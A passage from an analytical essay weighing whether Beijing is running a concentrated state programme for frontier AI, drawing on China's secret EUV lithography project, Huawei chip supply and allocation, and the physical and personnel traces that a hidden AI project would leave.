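The "new national system" (新型举国体制) that Johnson describes is the Party's update of an older way of directing strategic research. Under the old system, Mao's government built an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite between 1964 and 1970. The state owned the laboratories, assigned the scientists and paid for everything. In the new version, the leadership still sets the goals, but companies do much of the work and compete with one another.

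For AI, much of this has been support that many organisations can apply for. The Jamestown Foundation describes a 2023 competition in Anhui province that attracted more than 300 teams working on general AI. Winners could get help with financing and, if they moved their projects to the province, subsidies sometimes worth millions of dollars. The same year, the city of Beijing promised to pool computing power from several clouds, create open training data and fund research on large models. These measures make it cheaper to start an AI project in China, but they don't concentrate support on a single developer.

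The term "new national system" also covers advanced chipmaking, where the state has gone much further than it has on frontier models, so the term is weak evidence of how hard the state is pushing.

### The lithography programme

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, for around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make chips down to what the industry calls 7 nanometres, the most advanced level China has reached. The Taiwanese company TSMC reached that level in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips.

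Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret project in Shenzhen that completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's machines and built a much larger, cruder version. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers.

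The project was so secret that some recruits received identity cards in false names and had to use them at work. Huawei kept its chip teams apart, and members often slept on site during the week. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan.

| | Lithography | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | The government, with Huawei coordinating | Founders and company executives |
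| Secrecy | False names, isolated teams | Many companies publish weights and technical reports |
| Official deadline | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 | None announced |
| Central government money | Pays for a state project | Buys small stakes through an investment fund |

The account of the project depends on anonymous sources, but Reuters supported parts of it with patents, policy documents and a research institute's public recruitment notice. Later reports also describe a large state-backed effort. Li (2026) says in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* that Huawei is supporting makers of critical equipment for the older type of machine and connecting them with chipmakers.

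The chip project shows that Beijing will organise a crash programme when it thinks one is necessary. Ding Xuexiang reportedly runs the chip strategy, and his commission is also the top body for science and technology policy, so the people who could set up a similar programme for AI already know how to do it.

But frontier AI may not need the same treatment. A company developing an EUV machine would wait many years for its first sale, and nobody will sell China one in the meantime. A model developer can charge customers within weeks, and DeepSeek can raise billions from private investors. Beijing might consider AI at least as important as lithography and still see less reason to run the laboratories itself.

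Lithography could even be part of an AI strategy, since better machines would let China make better AI chips. If so, Beijing is thinking about the 2030s or later. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a guide and forecasts large-scale production with Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, though China can copy a route that ASML had to discover. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that in August 2026 China was making about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China reported more progress in October, but *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) found that China was still far behind ASML.

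The recruitment drive began in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the same chips are used in phones and weapons. The programme is therefore strong evidence that Beijing wants to make its own chips, but only weak evidence about what it expects from AGI.

### Would more money have bought more?

China might spend less than the United States simply because it can't buy enough chips. The worst shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its computing output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Electricity isn't the problem. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion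 of power generation as its main advantage.

So the gap in total spending is very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. How they divide up a limited supply of chips is stronger evidence, because a shortage makes concentration more valuable. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they would have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60% of Colossus 2. Horinger, Huawei's flagship site, had received only about 11% of the chips by August.

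Beijing couldn't have put all the chips in one place without hurting the banks, telecom operators and cloud companies that had bought them. A government that expected AI to be decisive within a few years might have accepted that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government with the decisive view had a 40% chance of concentrating chips this way by now, and one with the infrastructure view had a 2% chance. Beijing apparently hasn't done so, which would lower the probability of the decisive view from 50% to 38%. The drop is modest because a government can hold the decisive view without expecting the contest soon, and because Beijing may think several competing developers are more likely to succeed than one.

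### What a secret project would leave behind

All of this assumes that outsiders can see what Beijing is doing. How well Beijing could hide an AI project depends on the project's size. The table uses Horinger's ratios of chips, power and cost to computing capacity.

| Size of project | H100-equivalents | Ascend 910C chips | Power for the computers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 38,000 | 60 megawatts | $2.3 billion |
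| Matches Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.5 million | 2.4 gigawatts | $90 billion |

Beijing almost certainly doesn't have a secret equivalent of Colossus 2. One built on the 910C would have needed more of those chips than Huawei had sold by March. It would also use as much electricity as two large nuclear reactors produce, and its power lines and rows of cooling towers would be visible in satellite images.

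The smaller project would be easy to miss. It would need about 4% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold and would fit in one or two buildings like those at Horinger. Huawei could also hide it in part of a known data centre, since satellite images can show that fans are turning but not what the chips are computing. The only physical clue might be chips that Huawei had sold but that no customer seemed to be using.

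Army purchases could also indicate whether the state is concentrating computing power on frontier models. A tender for software to run an existing language model on a headquarters' own servers would suggest that the army was adopting AI much as a hospital or bank might. If the army instead sought tens of thousands of training chips, that would suggest a more ambitious aim, such as training its own frontier model. However, the army is unlikely to publish tenders for its most secret purchases.

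A secret project's people are harder to hide than its chips. The lithography project used false names, but reporters still learned about it from people who knew the work, and its researchers had left a trail of patents. But Reuters published its account about six years after the recruitment drive began and most of a year after the team finished the prototype. A two-year AI project might therefore be over before anyone reported it.

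A serious attempt to build AGI would probably also need some of the researchers who now work at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. If a dozen of the best stopped publishing and left their companies without joining others, colleagues and foreign competitors would notice. A researcher's absence from a foreign conference used to be a useful clue as well, but since the 2026 travel restrictions it may mean only that an official refused permission to travel.
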